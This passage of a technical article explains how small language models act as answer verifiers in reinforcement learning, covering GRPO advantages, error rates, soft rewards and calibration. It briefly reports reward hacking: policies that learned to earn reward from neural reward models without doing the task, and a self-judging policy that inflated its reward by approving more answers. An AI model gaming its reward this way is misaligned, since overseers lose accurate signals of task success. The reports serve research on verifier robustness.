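# Small language models as answer verifiers for reinforcement learning: accuracy, confidence scores and adversarial tests

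## What an answer verifier does in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on questions with known answers. The model in training, called the policy, writes several attempts at each question. A verifier compares each attempt with a stored correct answer (the reference answer) and returns a reward, usually 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. An update then makes the rewarded attempts more likely and the others less likely. The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for the later stages of language-model training. *Tulu 3* adapted reinforcement learning from human feedback by replacing the learned judge of quality with a checking function. According to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, most open reasoning models now rely on RLVR.

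Early verifiers were short programs. Many are now language models or contain one, and these models are mostly small, with roughly 0.5 to 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). In the basic form of RLVR, the verifier's output is the only information the policy gets about whether an answer was right, so the verifier's mistakes directly affect training.

### One training step

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of finding β when the acute angles α and β satisfy sin α = √5/5 and sin(α − β) = −√10/10. The reference answer is π/4.

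The policy first samples a group of responses to this prompt. Sampling is random, so some will be right and some wrong. Huang and colleagues sampled 8 responses for each of 1,024 prompts, or 8,192 responses per step. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, sampled 16 for each of 32 questions.

A response can run to thousands of tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes), but the verifier normally receives only the final answer. Developers usually instruct the policy to put that answer in a fixed place, such as inside a LaTeX `\boxed{}` command, so that a program can copy it out. Models often ignored the requested format on MATH, a set of competition problems, so *Tulu 3* tried three extraction patterns. Using three patterns instead of one sometimes raised reported scores by up to 10 points, with no change to the model. If extraction fails, the response cannot earn the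 reward, and *General-Reasoner* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives it −0.5.

Next comes the comparison. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, write the verifier as a function of the question $x$, the response $y_i$ and the reference answer $y_{\text{ref}}$:

$$r_i = \psi(x, y_i, y_{\text{ref}}) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y_i \text{ is equivalent to } y_{\text{ref}} \text{ given } x\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

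Some verifiers return a score between 0 and 1 instead of a verdict of correct or incorrect. If either kind receives only the final answer, a response that reaches π/4 by mistake gets the same reward as one that reaches it through correct trigonometry.

The last part of the step turns rewards into an update. The common algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Older methods train an extra network to predict how much reward a prompt should bring. GRPO uses the group's own average as the baseline, and gives each response an advantage:

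$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $G$ is the group size and std is the standard deviation. Suppose the verifier accepts two of eight responses. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each accepted response gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each rejected one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero. Every token in a response gets that response's advantage, and the update raises the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lowers the probability of the rest. To keep the update small, the objective stops increasing once a token's probability has moved beyond a set ratio of its old value, and an optional penalty discourages drift from a frozen copy of the model.

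Rare successes count for more. If the verifier had accepted only one response of the eight, that response would have received about +2.65.

Now suppose a third response was also right but gave the angle as 45°, and the verifier rejected it. Its advantage is −0.58 instead of the +1.29 that a correct verdict would have given, so the update makes a correct answer less likely. The advantage of the two accepted responses is also too high, at +1.73 instead of +1.29.

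When all eight rewards are equal, every numerator is zero and the group's rewards contribute nothing. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) notes that this is true "however many of those rollouts were wrong" (a rollout is one sampled response). So on a hard question, where perhaps one response in eight is right, a single wrong rejection can remove the whole group's signal. Gupta and Joshi describe two variants that change this part of the algorithm. DAPO filters out groups with equal rewards, and Dr. GRPO drops the division by the standard deviation.

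### Why exact matching fails

The crudest verifier checks whether two strings are identical. It would not match "45°" with "π/4", though they mean the same thing in a question about an angle. Huang and colleagues give similar pairs: "0.5π" and "90°", and "3 hours" and "180 minutes".

Programmers can fix some of this. A rule-based verifier is a collection of hand-written matching and algebra rules. The better ones parse LaTeX and test whether two expressions are mathematically equal, so 1/2 matches 0.5. But no set of rules covers every correct answer. One question in the same study asks how many intersection points the diagonals of an n-sided polygon have. The reference answer is $C_n^4$, the number of ways to choose four corners out of n. The rules rejected the response $n(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)/24$, which is the same quantity written out.

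Outside mathematics, rule-based verifiers can fail over ordinary differences in units or wording. Ma and colleagues list a rejected answer of 4.9 N·m where the reference was 4.9 J, and a full sentence giving partial pressures of 30.0 and 26.32 torr where the reference was "30.0 torr, 26.3 torr". Adding rules would not fix every such failure. A newton-metre has the same dimensions as a joule, but physicists also use it for torque, so a rule that always treated the two as equivalent would be wrong for some questions. The main reason to use a language model is that equivalence depends on the question, which the model can take as input along with both answers.

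Rules cannot check the answers to many real exam questions. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that only 60.3% of mathematical questions, and 45.4% of questions across many subjects, had a single numerical answer that rules could check. The reference answers in its school-mathematics data averaged 34 to 54 words, depending on the level, compared with about one word in the standard mathematics test sets. The standard sets partly reflect the limits of the verifiers, because people building training data tend to exclude questions that a program cannot mark. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) criticises data for graduate-level science on these grounds. Answers in that field may be matrices or piecewise functions, and the paper found math-verify, a popular rule-based verifier, "surprisingly fragile".

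### Why the model is usually small

DeepSeek-AI trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero for 10,400 steps with 512 responses per step, so it had about 5.3 million responses to mark in one run. It marked them with rules, which take almost no compute. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, lists "no second model to serve" among the advantages of rules. A model verifier needs memory on the same expensive processors that the policy uses, and it has to run for every response it marks.

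Ma and colleagues say a leading model such as Gemini 2.0 could judge equivalence well but would be impractical at this scale, so they used its verdicts to train a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier. Su and colleagues similarly trained a 7-billion-parameter verifier, with a 72-billion-parameter model as the teacher. Verifiers this small can add only modest overhead. Xu and colleagues report a 6% overhead for a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier that outputs only a verdict, while Huang and colleagues report 25.7% more training time with one of the same size that writes out its reasoning first. The reasoning probably explains part of the gap, since Xu and colleagues dropped a reasoning version of their own verifier as too slow, but the training set-ups also differ in other ways.

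Using a small verifier is a compromise, and not all researchers accept it. Aggarwal and colleagues regard a strong verifier as essential when the answers are complicated mathematical objects, and they got their best results with a verifier of about 120 billion parameters, GPT-OSS-120B.

### Three ways to combine rules and models

DeepSeek-AI used only rule-based rewards for mathematics, code and logic. It avoided neural reward models for these tasks because, in large training runs, policies had learned to earn reward from such models without doing the task (reward hacking), and because retraining the reward models would have required more computation. Rules take little computation and give repeatable results, but they restrict training to questions that rules can mark.

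Ma and colleagues instead let a model decide every case. Their verifier receives the question, the reference answer and the short extracted answer, writes a line of reasoning and ends with true or false. An accepted answer earns a reward of 1, minus up to 0.5 if its length differs from that of the reference. Using only a model allows training to cover chemistry or finance, but every verdict depends on a small network, even in easy cases that a string comparison would have settled.

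A hybrid verifier checks each answer with rules first and calls the model only if the rules reject it. Both Xu and colleagues and Huang and colleagues use this design. The reason for it is that answers the rules accept are almost always correct, but many of the answers they reject are correct too. Because the model can overturn only rejections, a hybrid accepts more correct answers than the rules alone, but inevitably also some more wrong ones.

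A hybrid verifier saves computation only on the responses its rules accept. If the rules accept two responses in a group of eight, the model must still check the other six. On hard questions, or early in training when most answers are wrong, a hybrid calls its model almost as often as a model-only verifier would.

### Four outcomes and five measures

A verdict can be right or wrong in two ways each. The counts below are invented, for a verifier that has marked 1,000 responses.

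| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is correct | 360 (true positives) | 40 (false negatives) | 400 |
| Answer is wrong | 30 (false positives) | 570 (true negatives) | 600 |
| Total | 390 | 610 | 1,000 |

Filling in such a table requires a more trusted label for each answer, which can come from people, a stronger model or an exact check. Researchers often call this an oracle label. All the usual measures can then be calculated from the four counts.

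| Measure | Definition | Here |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate (FPR) | share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts | 30/600 = 5% |
| False negative rate (FNR) | share of correct answers that the verifier rejects | 40/400 = 10% |
| Precision | share of accepted answers that are correct | 360/390 ≈ 92.3% |
| Recall | share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, or 1 − FNR | 360/400 = 90% |
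| Youden index (J) | 1 − FPR − FNR | 1 − 0.05 − 0.10 = 0.85 |

In training, J is the difference between the average reward for a correct answer and the average reward for a wrong one. For this verifier, those averages are 0.90 and 0.05, so J is 0.85. A perfect verifier has a J of 1. A verifier that accepts everything or rejects everything has a J of 0, even though rejecting everything would be 60% accurate on the responses in the table. If J is negative, wrong answers receive more reward on average than correct ones.

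Precision is harder to interpret than the other measures because it depends on how good the policy is. Suppose the same verifier, with an FPR of 5% and recall of 90%, grades 1,000 responses to much harder questions, and only 100 of the responses are correct. It accepts 90 correct answers and 45 wrong ones, so precision falls from 92% to 67%, while J stays at 0.85. Two studies can therefore correctly report very different precision for the same verifier.

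The precision and recall of a hybrid verifier also depend on which responses are counted. Suppose that the verifier in the table is a hybrid whose rules accepted 340 of the 400 correct answers and none of the wrong ones. The model then received the other 660 responses, 60 of them correct, and accepted 20 correct and 30 wrong. The model has a precision of 40% and a recall of 33% on those 660 responses, while the whole system has a precision of 92% and a recall of 90% on all 1,000. Huang and colleagues publish figures of both kinds.

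### Judging with and without a reference answer

A small verifier and a reward model are both networks that score responses, but the reward model in ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback has no answer key. It learns from people's preferences between pairs of responses, then scores the overall quality of new ones. DeepSeek-AI used models of this type for general, non-reasoning prompts, which have no single correct answer.

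Verifying an answer is easier with a reference answer to compare it against. Su and colleagues argue that judging a solution without a reference is as hard as finding the first mistake in it, which for a difficult problem may take nearly as much skill as solving it. With a reference, the verifier only has to decide whether two short answers mean the same thing. They found that two different models, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, agreed almost perfectly on such judgements when experts had written the references. The task is simple enough that a model with 1.5 billion parameters could plausibly verify the answers of a policy several times its size. However, somebody must supply a correct reference answer for every question. Xu and colleagues found three questions with wrong references while checking a widely used mathematics dataset.

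A model's name does not always show whether it is a verifier. Su and colleagues call their 7-billion-parameter model a reward model, but it is a verifier in the sense used here because it receives the reference answer with every response.

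## How a verifier's judgement becomes a reward score

At each step, a language model acting as a verifier computes a raw score, or logit, for every token it could print next, and converts these scores into probabilities. Developers can base the reward on the printed verdict alone or on the token probabilities, and the choice affects what the policy learns.

### From logits to a probability

Suppose the prompt tells a verifier to print 1 if the response matches the reference answer and 0 if it does not. The softmax function exponentiates each logit $\ell_v$ and divides by the total over all tokens:

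$$p(v) = \frac{e^{\ell_v}}{\sum_u e^{\ell_u}}$$

Suppose the logits are 4.0 for "1", 2.0 for "0" and 1.0 for "The", with every other token low enough to ignore. The exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 64.7. Dividing each by this total gives probabilities of 0.844 for "1", 0.114 for "0" and 0.042 for "The". The 4.2% for "The" is the chance that the model starts a sentence instead of following the instruction. With a real vocabulary, this stray probability spreads over many tokens, including other ways of writing the verdict, such as "Yes" or "one".

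### Hard and soft rewards

Su and colleagues define two rewards from these probabilities. Let $c$ be the verdict token, which they sample from the verifier. The hard reward is 1 if $c$ is 1, and 0 otherwise. The soft reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} p(1) & \text{if } c = 1\\ 1 - p(0) & \text{if } c = 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In the example, a verdict of 1 gives a reward of 0.844. If the sampling produces a 0, the reward is 1 − 0.114 = 0.886. The response is therefore rewarded slightly more for a rejection than for an acceptance, because $1 - p(0)$ includes the 4.2% probability of "The".

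This matters more when the verifier puts probability on tokens other than 0 and 1. Suppose that for a wrong answer $p(0)$ is 0.60, $p(1)$ is 0.05 and other tokens share the remaining 0.35. A verdict of 0 then earns $1 - p(0) = 0.40$. Using $p(1)$ whatever the verdict would give 0.05, and rescaling over the two verdict tokens would give 0.05/0.65 ≈ 0.08. The problem mostly disappears if the verifier puts nearly all its probability on the two verdict tokens, as fine-tuning on verdicts alone should encourage. The code also has to read the right tokens, because the equations use 1 and 0 but the prompt that Su and colleagues printed asks for YES or NO.

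They compared the two rewards by training a 7-billion-parameter policy on 30,000 questions from each of their two datasets. Their 7-billion-parameter verifier supplied the rewards, and they trained the policy with three algorithms related to GRPO. The table gives the policy's percentage accuracy after training.

| Algorithm | Mathematics, hard | Mathematics, soft | Many subjects, hard | Many subjects, soft |
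|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 62.5 | 62.2 | 27.3 | 31.2 |
| REINFORCE++ | 62.0 | 61.3 | 29.1 | 29.0 |
| RLOO | 63.0 | 62.9 | 28.1 | 30.0 |

Soft rewards made little difference in mathematics. Su and colleagues suggest that the verifier was almost certain of its verdicts there, which would make the two kinds of reward nearly equal. Across many subjects, soft rewards helped with two algorithms but not with the third. The pattern was similar with the 72-billion-parameter teacher as the verifier, except that soft rewards lowered REINFORCE++'s score by 1.5 points. The test set had 6,000 questions, so each score has a sampling error of only about 0.6 points, and the gains of 1.9 and 3.9 points are probably not due to chance in which questions were chosen. But the same teacher also graded the test answers, so a policy that had learned to exploit a quirk shared by the small verifier and the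 teacher would look more accurate than it was.

A graded reward can work less well than a binary one. Su and colleagues also tried a soft version of the rule-based reward, which measured word overlap between the response and the reference answer. With RLOO, accuracy in mathematics was 44.6% with the soft reward and 58.5% with the binary one. They suspect that extra words in correct answers lowered the overlap.

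### A verdict after written reasoning

A direct-verdict verifier outputs its verdict as the first token, so the verdict's probability is available immediately. A generative verifier generates its reasoning first, so the probability of its verdict token depends on that reasoning.

Suppose that a generative verifier, given a borderline answer, would write reasoning that favours a match 70% of the time and reasoning that opposes one 30% of the time. After a line such as "so the two expressions are equal", the probability of the token "1", which means acceptance, might be 0.99. After the opposite conclusion, it might be 0.01. Averaged over all the reasoning the verifier could write, the probability of acceptance is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01 ≈ 0.70. But a single run gives either 0.99 or 0.01, so the final token's probability doesn't show the uncertainty over which reasoning the verifier would write.

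Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that models' score distributions were narrower after reasoning in every setting they measured. The models scored the quality of chat responses from 1 to 9. With that scale converted to run from 0 to 1, the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's score distribution was 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 with it. For Llama-3.1-8B, which is closer in size to a small verifier, it was 0.101 without reasoning and 0.060 with it.

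The lost spread contained useful information. When Wang and colleagues used the mean of Llama's score distribution to predict which of two responses people preferred, accuracy was 79.3% without reasoning and 72.7% with it. But reasoning helped small judges when they had to name the better response directly. On one such task, a 7-billion-parameter judge's accuracy was 75.4% with reasoning and 33.4% without it.

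None of these judges had a reference answer. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) tested the two designs on reference matching, using Qwen-3 and Gemma-3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and questions from 15 benchmarks. Reasoning before giving a verdict did not improve accuracy. The correctness labels came from a larger model that also answered without reasoning, which could have slightly favoured the direct verdicts, although people agreed with 97.5% of a sample of the labels. The study did not compare the spread of probabilities, so the sharpening of a small verifier's verdict on reference matching is reasonably inferred from Wang and colleagues' work rather than measured.

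If the inference holds, the soft reward from one run of a generative verifier is close to a hard reward, and the verifier's extra tokens don't produce a usefully graded score.

### Averaging verdicts and finer scales

Running the verifier several times and using the share of acceptances gives a graded score. If the verifier accepts a given response with probability 0.7, a single verdict has a standard deviation of 0.46, and averaging eight independent verdicts reduces this to 0.16. Averaging does not correct a consistent error. If the verifier accepts a certain wrong answer 90% of the time, more runs bring the score closer to 0.9. Each run also takes as much compute as the first. Su and colleagues took majority votes from their 72-billion-parameter model and found that its agreement with GPT-4o hardly depended on the number of votes, so they used a single vote.

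Another way is to ask for a score on a longer scale and average over the probabilities of the levels. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, used 20 levels, which they labelled with letters so that they could read the probability of each. The score is the expected value

$$R = \sum_{g=1}^{20} p(v_g)\,\phi(v_g)$$

where $v_g$ is the token for level $g$ and $\phi$ turns it into a number. If a model gives level 16 a probability of 0.5, level 15 a probability of 0.3 and level 10 a probability of 0.2, the expected value is 14.5, or 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. An ordinary judge would report 16 and discard the rest.

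Kwok and colleagues tested the expected-value score with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is much larger than a small verifier, on pairs of attempts at command-line tasks with no reference answer. The successful attempt scored higher in 73.1% of pairs with 1 score token and in 77.5% with 20. Averaging 16 evaluations instead of using one raised that share from 74.7% to 77.5%. An ordinary judge gave both attempts the same score in 26.7% of comparisons, while the expected value never produced a tie.

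In a test by Kwok and colleagues, replacing a judge's single score with its expected value eliminated ties but introduced wrong orderings. They scored one pair of attempts 100 times. With single scores on a five-point scale, the judge put the correct attempt ahead 12 times, tied the two 88 times and never put the wrong one ahead. With the expected value on the same scale, the correct attempt came out ahead 69 times and the wrong one 31 times. With 20 levels, the correct attempt came out ahead 77 times and the wrong one 23 times. The expected value is better for picking the correct attempt, since a tie forces a coin toss. In reinforcement learning, however, a wrong ordering pushes the policy in the wrong direction, while a tie between two responses does no harm.

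### Small differences under GRPO

GRPO magnifies small differences between soft scores because it divides each reward's deviation from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the verifier gives four wrong answers soft scores of 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.02. The mean is 0.03 and the population standard deviation is about 0.01225. The third answer therefore gets an advantage of 0.02/0.01225 ≈ +1.63, and the first and last get about −0.82 each.

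The verifier correctly judged all four answers wrong and was nearly certain each time. With hard rewards, all four would get 0 and the group would contribute nothing to the update. With soft rewards, the update reinforces one of the wrong answers almost as strongly as hard rewards would reinforce the only correct answer in a group of four, which would have an advantage of +1.73.

Several changes to the algorithm reduce the effect. Dr. GRPO omits the division, which would leave the third answer with an advantage of 0.02. Su and colleagues divided by the standard deviation of a whole batch. If that were 0.4, the third answer's advantage would be 0.05. Their good results with soft rewards therefore do not show that soft rewards are safe when each group's rewards are scaled by that group's own standard deviation. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) also uses continuous rewards, but drops any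 prompt whose rewards have a standard deviation below a threshold that moves with the recent average. Without this filter, accuracy fell from 55.4% to 52.5% on TheoremQA, a test of applying theorems, and from 56.5% to 55.1% on Minerva, a set of mathematical and scientific problems.

Some researchers want the policy to learn from differences between wrong answers. Yu and colleagues argue that if the reference answer is 200, 199 is generally a better response than 1. They added a continuous score to rule-based rewards in mathematics, and accuracy rose by 4 points on TheoremQA and fell by 1 on Minerva. Kwok and colleagues added scores for the quality of the reasoning to the usual correctness reward, partly so that the policy could still learn from groups with no correct answer. Their policy, Qwen3-8B, then needed about 10% fewer steps to reach the same accuracy on MATH.

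These scores were meant to measure progress towards a solution. A small verifier that sees only final answers has much less evidence of that progress. If it gives one wrong answer 0.05 and another 0.02, the first may score higher only because it has a matching unit or a similar length.

### Calibration

A soft score can be read as the probability that a response is correct only if the verifier is calibrated. A verifier is calibrated if about 80% of the responses it scores at about 0.8 are correct, and likewise for every other score.

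The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort $N$ responses into $M$ bins by score, find the gap between the average score and the share correct in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by its bin's size $n_m$:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{share correct}_m - \text{average score}_m\bigr|$$

Suppose a verifier's scores fall into two bins. The first holds 600 responses with an average score of 0.05, and 10% of them are correct. The second holds 400 with an average score of 0.95, and 85% of them are correct. The gaps between average score and accuracy are 0.05 and 0.10, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07. The result depends on the number of bins. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that when most answers are right, a model that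 is always highly confident can get a misleadingly low ECE. The Brier score, which doesn't use bins, is the average squared difference between each score and the outcome, where a correct response counts as 1 and an incorrect one as 0.

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that calibration does not guarantee discrimination, which means ranking correct responses above wrong ones. If 40% of a policy's answers are correct, a verifier that scores every answer at 0.4 has an ECE of zero but gives the policy no information about which answers are correct. For this reason, *CALIBER* (2026), a study of how confident models are before and after reasoning, reports the area under the ROC curve (AUC) alongside ECE and the Brier score. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one,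 with ties counting as half. A score that carries no information has an AUC of 0.5.

For GRPO, how well a verifier separates correct answers from wrong ones within a group matters more than its calibration. A verifier that gives every correct answer 0.52 and every wrong one 0.51 is badly calibrated, but GRPO subtracts the group's mean score and divides by the standard deviation, so the advantages are the same as a perfect verifier would produce. Calibration matters more when developers apply a fixed threshold, compare scores between different questions, or send uncertain cases to a stronger model.

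There is little evidence on how well calibrated small verifiers are. The most direct comes from Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, who trained a 210-million-parameter model to judge a response from the question, the response and the reference answer. The model is an encoder, which reads text and outputs a score without generating any text. They found its raw scores reasonably calibrated, and nearly perfectly calibrated after temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant, here 1.75. This lowers a score of 0.95 to 0.84, so the original scores were somewhat too extreme. No score crosses 0.5, so verdicts at that threshold do not change. The model was trained on about a million labelled examples, and a general-purpose model that is only prompted to verify answers may be much less well calibrated.

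*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) measured models' confidence in their own answers, which is a different task from verification. Across seven datasets, Qwen3 4B had an average ECE of 0.163 and an AUC of 0.806, while the 30-billion-parameter version had 0.116 and 0.810. The larger model was better calibrated but hardly any better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Models trained with reinforcement learning were particularly miscalibrated.

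Developers can also try to train a verifier to be confident only when it is right. Kato, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-aware pseudo-label selection and verifier training for semi-supervised LLM reasoning*, did this with two 3-billion-parameter models that judged worked solutions without a reference answer. They measured confidence by entropy, $H$, which is near zero when one token has almost all the probability. The verifier's own reward during training was

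$$R = \pm\log_{10}\frac{1}{H + 10^{-6}}$$

with a plus sign for a correct verdict and a minus sign for a wrong one. If the verifier splits its probability 99 to 1 between two tokens, the entropy is 0.056 (using natural logarithms) and it gains or loses about 1.25. If it splits it 70 to 30, it gains or loses only about 0.21.

This penalises confident mistakes, but it does not encourage a verifier to report its true chance of being right. Suppose a verifier is right 60% of the time on some kind of question. If it reports 99% confidence, its average reward is about 0.6 × 1.25 − 0.4 × 1.25 = 0.25. If it reports 60%, the average is less than 0.04. The verifier therefore maximises its reward by reporting extreme confidence whenever it is right more than half the time. With a reward based on the Brier score, the average would be highest if it reported 60%.

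The results were mixed. Kato and colleagues measured how well precision held up as they kept more of the verifier's accepted solutions, starting with those it was most confident in. On this measure, the Llama-based verifier averaged 71.9, compared with 68.8 after ordinary GRPO training for correctness, but the Qwen-based one averaged 74.1, compared with 76.5 after ordinary training. They did not report ECE. They ran each condition once and used the verifiers to select training examples, not to supply rewards during reinforcement learning.

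### The policy's own probability of the reference answer

The score can also come from the policy itself, without a second model to judge the answer. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2025) describes one such method, VeriFree. The policy writes its reasoning $z$ for a question $x$, and the trainer puts the reference answer $y^*$ where the policy's answer would go. The reward is the probability that the policy gives to the reference answer, $\pi(y^* \mid x, z)$.

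If only one string counts as correct, VeriFree's reward equals the average reward from exact matching. Exact matching gives a sampled answer 1 if it is $y^*$ and 0 otherwise, so the expected reward for a piece of reasoning is the probability of $y^*$. Suppose $y^*$ is "π/4" and, after some reasoning, the policy would give that answer 30% of the time. Exact matching then gives a reward of 1 for 30% of samples and 0 for the rest, while VeriFree gives 0.3 every time. Zhou and colleagues prove that removing the randomness of sampling the final answer cannot increase the variance of the updates.

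However, the equivalence holds only for exact matching, not for a verifier that recognises other forms of the answer. If the reference answer is "π/4" and the policy's reasoning leads it to write "45°", the reward is only the probability the policy still gives to "π/4". Zhou and colleagues still found that one reference form was enough to learn from. With a 1.7-billion-parameter policy, VeriFree reached 46.9% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 47.0% for training with a model verifier.

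VeriFree multiplies the probabilities of the answer's tokens, so one unlikely token can make the whole score very low. RLPR takes the mean of the probabilities. Yu and colleagues compare token probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 with 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9. The products differ by a factor of five, but the means are almost the same, at 0.54 and 0.55. When they replaced the mean with the product in RLPR training, accuracy on TheoremQA fell from 55.4% to 33.5%.

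RLPR also subtracts the score that the reference answer gets with no reasoning, and sets negative results to zero. This is meant to stop the policy from earning reward for answers that were easy to guess. In GRPO, subtracting the same amount from the score of every response to a prompt would cancel out, so any benefit there must come from the cut-off at zero, which gives the same score of zero to all reasoning that makes the reference answer less likely.

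To compare the scores, Yu and colleagues had people label eight responses to each of 50 general and 50 mathematical prompts, chosen so that every prompt had both correct and wrong responses, and then calculated the AUC of each scoring method. On the general prompts, rules scored 0.61, the 1.5-billion-parameter verifier from *General-Reasoner* scored 0.69, and RLPR scored about 0.90. On the mathematical prompts, rules scored 0.95, the verifier scored 0.92, and RLPR was at least slightly better than the verifier. RLPR still beat the verifier on both sets when a 0.5-billion-parameter model supplied the probabilities.

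Part of the gap arises because the verifier printed only true or false, so many pairs of responses tied, and AUC gives half credit for a tie. For a binary verdict, AUC is (1 + J)/2, where J is the Youden index, so an AUC of 0.69 corresponds to a J of roughly 0.38. That is poor for a verifier, but a soft score from the same model might have ranked the responses better. Yu and colleagues attributed most of its errors to trouble understanding complex responses and to outputs that their code could not parse. The exact figures are also uncertain because each set had only 50 prompts.

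In training, RLPR averaged 53.6% over seven benchmarks, compared with 52.0% for *General-Reasoner* and 49.4% for VeriFree, which Yu and colleagues ran themselves. RLPR's advantage may not extend to long answers. VeriFree's reward is close to zero on these, since a 100-token answer has a probability of about 0.00003 if each token has a probability of 0.9. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compared several such rewards on short mathematical answers and on long answers, including proofs. Only rewards based on the logarithm of the probability worked in every setting, while RLPR's mean failed in at least one. On long answers, even the rewards based on the logarithm only matched ordinary supervised training, and by then the policy had stopped writing much reasoning.

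### Checklists, and policies that judge themselves

When a task has several requirements, a graded score can be based on how many the response meets. In *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026), a model turns each prompt into a checklist, a verifier checks the response against each item, and the reward is the share of items passed. If a prompt sets a number of bullet points, names a city to include and bans a certain word, a response that meets two of these requirements earns 2/3.

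Averaging over the $K$ items in a checklist reduces noise. If the items' errors are independent, the variance of the reward is at most $1/(4K)$. However, averaging also gives incomplete responses partial credit. Dash and colleagues show that, on wrong responses, a checklist is guaranteed to improve the update only if the reduction in noise outweighs this partial credit.

GPT-OSS-20B judged individual checklist items much more accurately than whole responses, with a J of 0.59 compared with 0.14. Training a 7-billion-parameter policy on its checklist scores raised accuracy on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, from 73.9% to 84.2%. With exact rule-based checks, accuracy reached 88.9%. These tasks have no reference answers, but developers could split a reference answer with several parts into items in the same way.

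Dash and colleagues then let the policy act as its own verifier. In VeriFree and RLPR the policy also sets its own reward, but the reference answer is fixed, so the policy can raise its reward only by making that text more likely. A policy that issues verdicts can raise its reward more easily by saying yes more often. Accuracy on IFEval fell from 73.9% to 55.1% within 400 steps as the verdicts became more permissive. They prevented the collapse by also training the policy on labelled verdicts and penalising yes verdicts on responses that had failed overall. With eight votes per item, the best version reached 77.0% after 100 steps, whereas a separate GPT-OSS-20B verifier had brought the policy to 82.4% after 200 steps.

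## What theory predicts when some rewards are wrong

Most of the theory assumes that a verifier's errors are random, in which case a short calculation gives their effect on training. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, and systematic if it also depends on the question and the response. For example, a verifier that rejects each correct answer with 10% probability makes random errors, and one that rejects every answer given in degrees makes systematic errors.

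### Random errors shrink the learning signal

Let $c$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer earns FPR on average and a correct one earns $J$ more, so

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid c] = \text{FPR} + J\,c$$

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward. If a share $\bar c$ of the group is correct, that mean is FPR + $J\bar c$ on average, so

$$\mathbb{E}[r_i - \bar r] = J\,(c_i - \bar c)$$

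The FPR term cancels because it adds the same amount to every response's expected reward, leaving the signal from a perfect verifier multiplied by $J$. For example, a verifier with an FPR of 5% and recall of 90% has a $J$ of 0.85. In a group with two correct answers out of eight, perfect rewards would put the correct answers 0.75 above the mean and the wrong ones 0.25 below it. With this verifier, they would be 0.64 above and 0.21 below on average.

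Dr. GRPO stops there, but GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which the errors change too. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, show that the errors multiply GRPO's signal by

$$J \times \frac{\sigma}{\tilde\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation that perfect rewards would have and $\tilde\sigma$ is that of the actual rewards. This product equals the correlation between reward and correctness. When a quarter of the answers are correct, the extra factor is 0.98 and hardly matters. When one in twenty is correct, it is 0.75, and only 64% of the signal is left. Perfect rewards would nearly all be zero on such a question, and a few false positives add a lot of variation.

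### What happens above, at and below zero

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turned this into a prediction about whole training runs. They treat each question as a choice between a few recurring ways of answering it, some right and some wrong, and follow the total probability $w$ of the wrong ones. With one right way and one wrong way, the equation is

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\tilde\sigma}\,w^2(1-w)^2$$

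where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Every factor except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ sets the direction. If $J$ is positive, wrong answers die out. If it is zero, the policy drifts without improving, and if it is negative, wrong answers take over. The size of a positive $J$ affects only the speed: at 0.5, training needs roughly twice as many steps. The equation also implies that nothing happens on a question that the policy never gets right, whatever the verifier's quality.

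They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs. They used unit tests as the perfect verifier and randomly flipped some of its verdicts. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 steps. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

| J | FPR | FNR | Solved after training |
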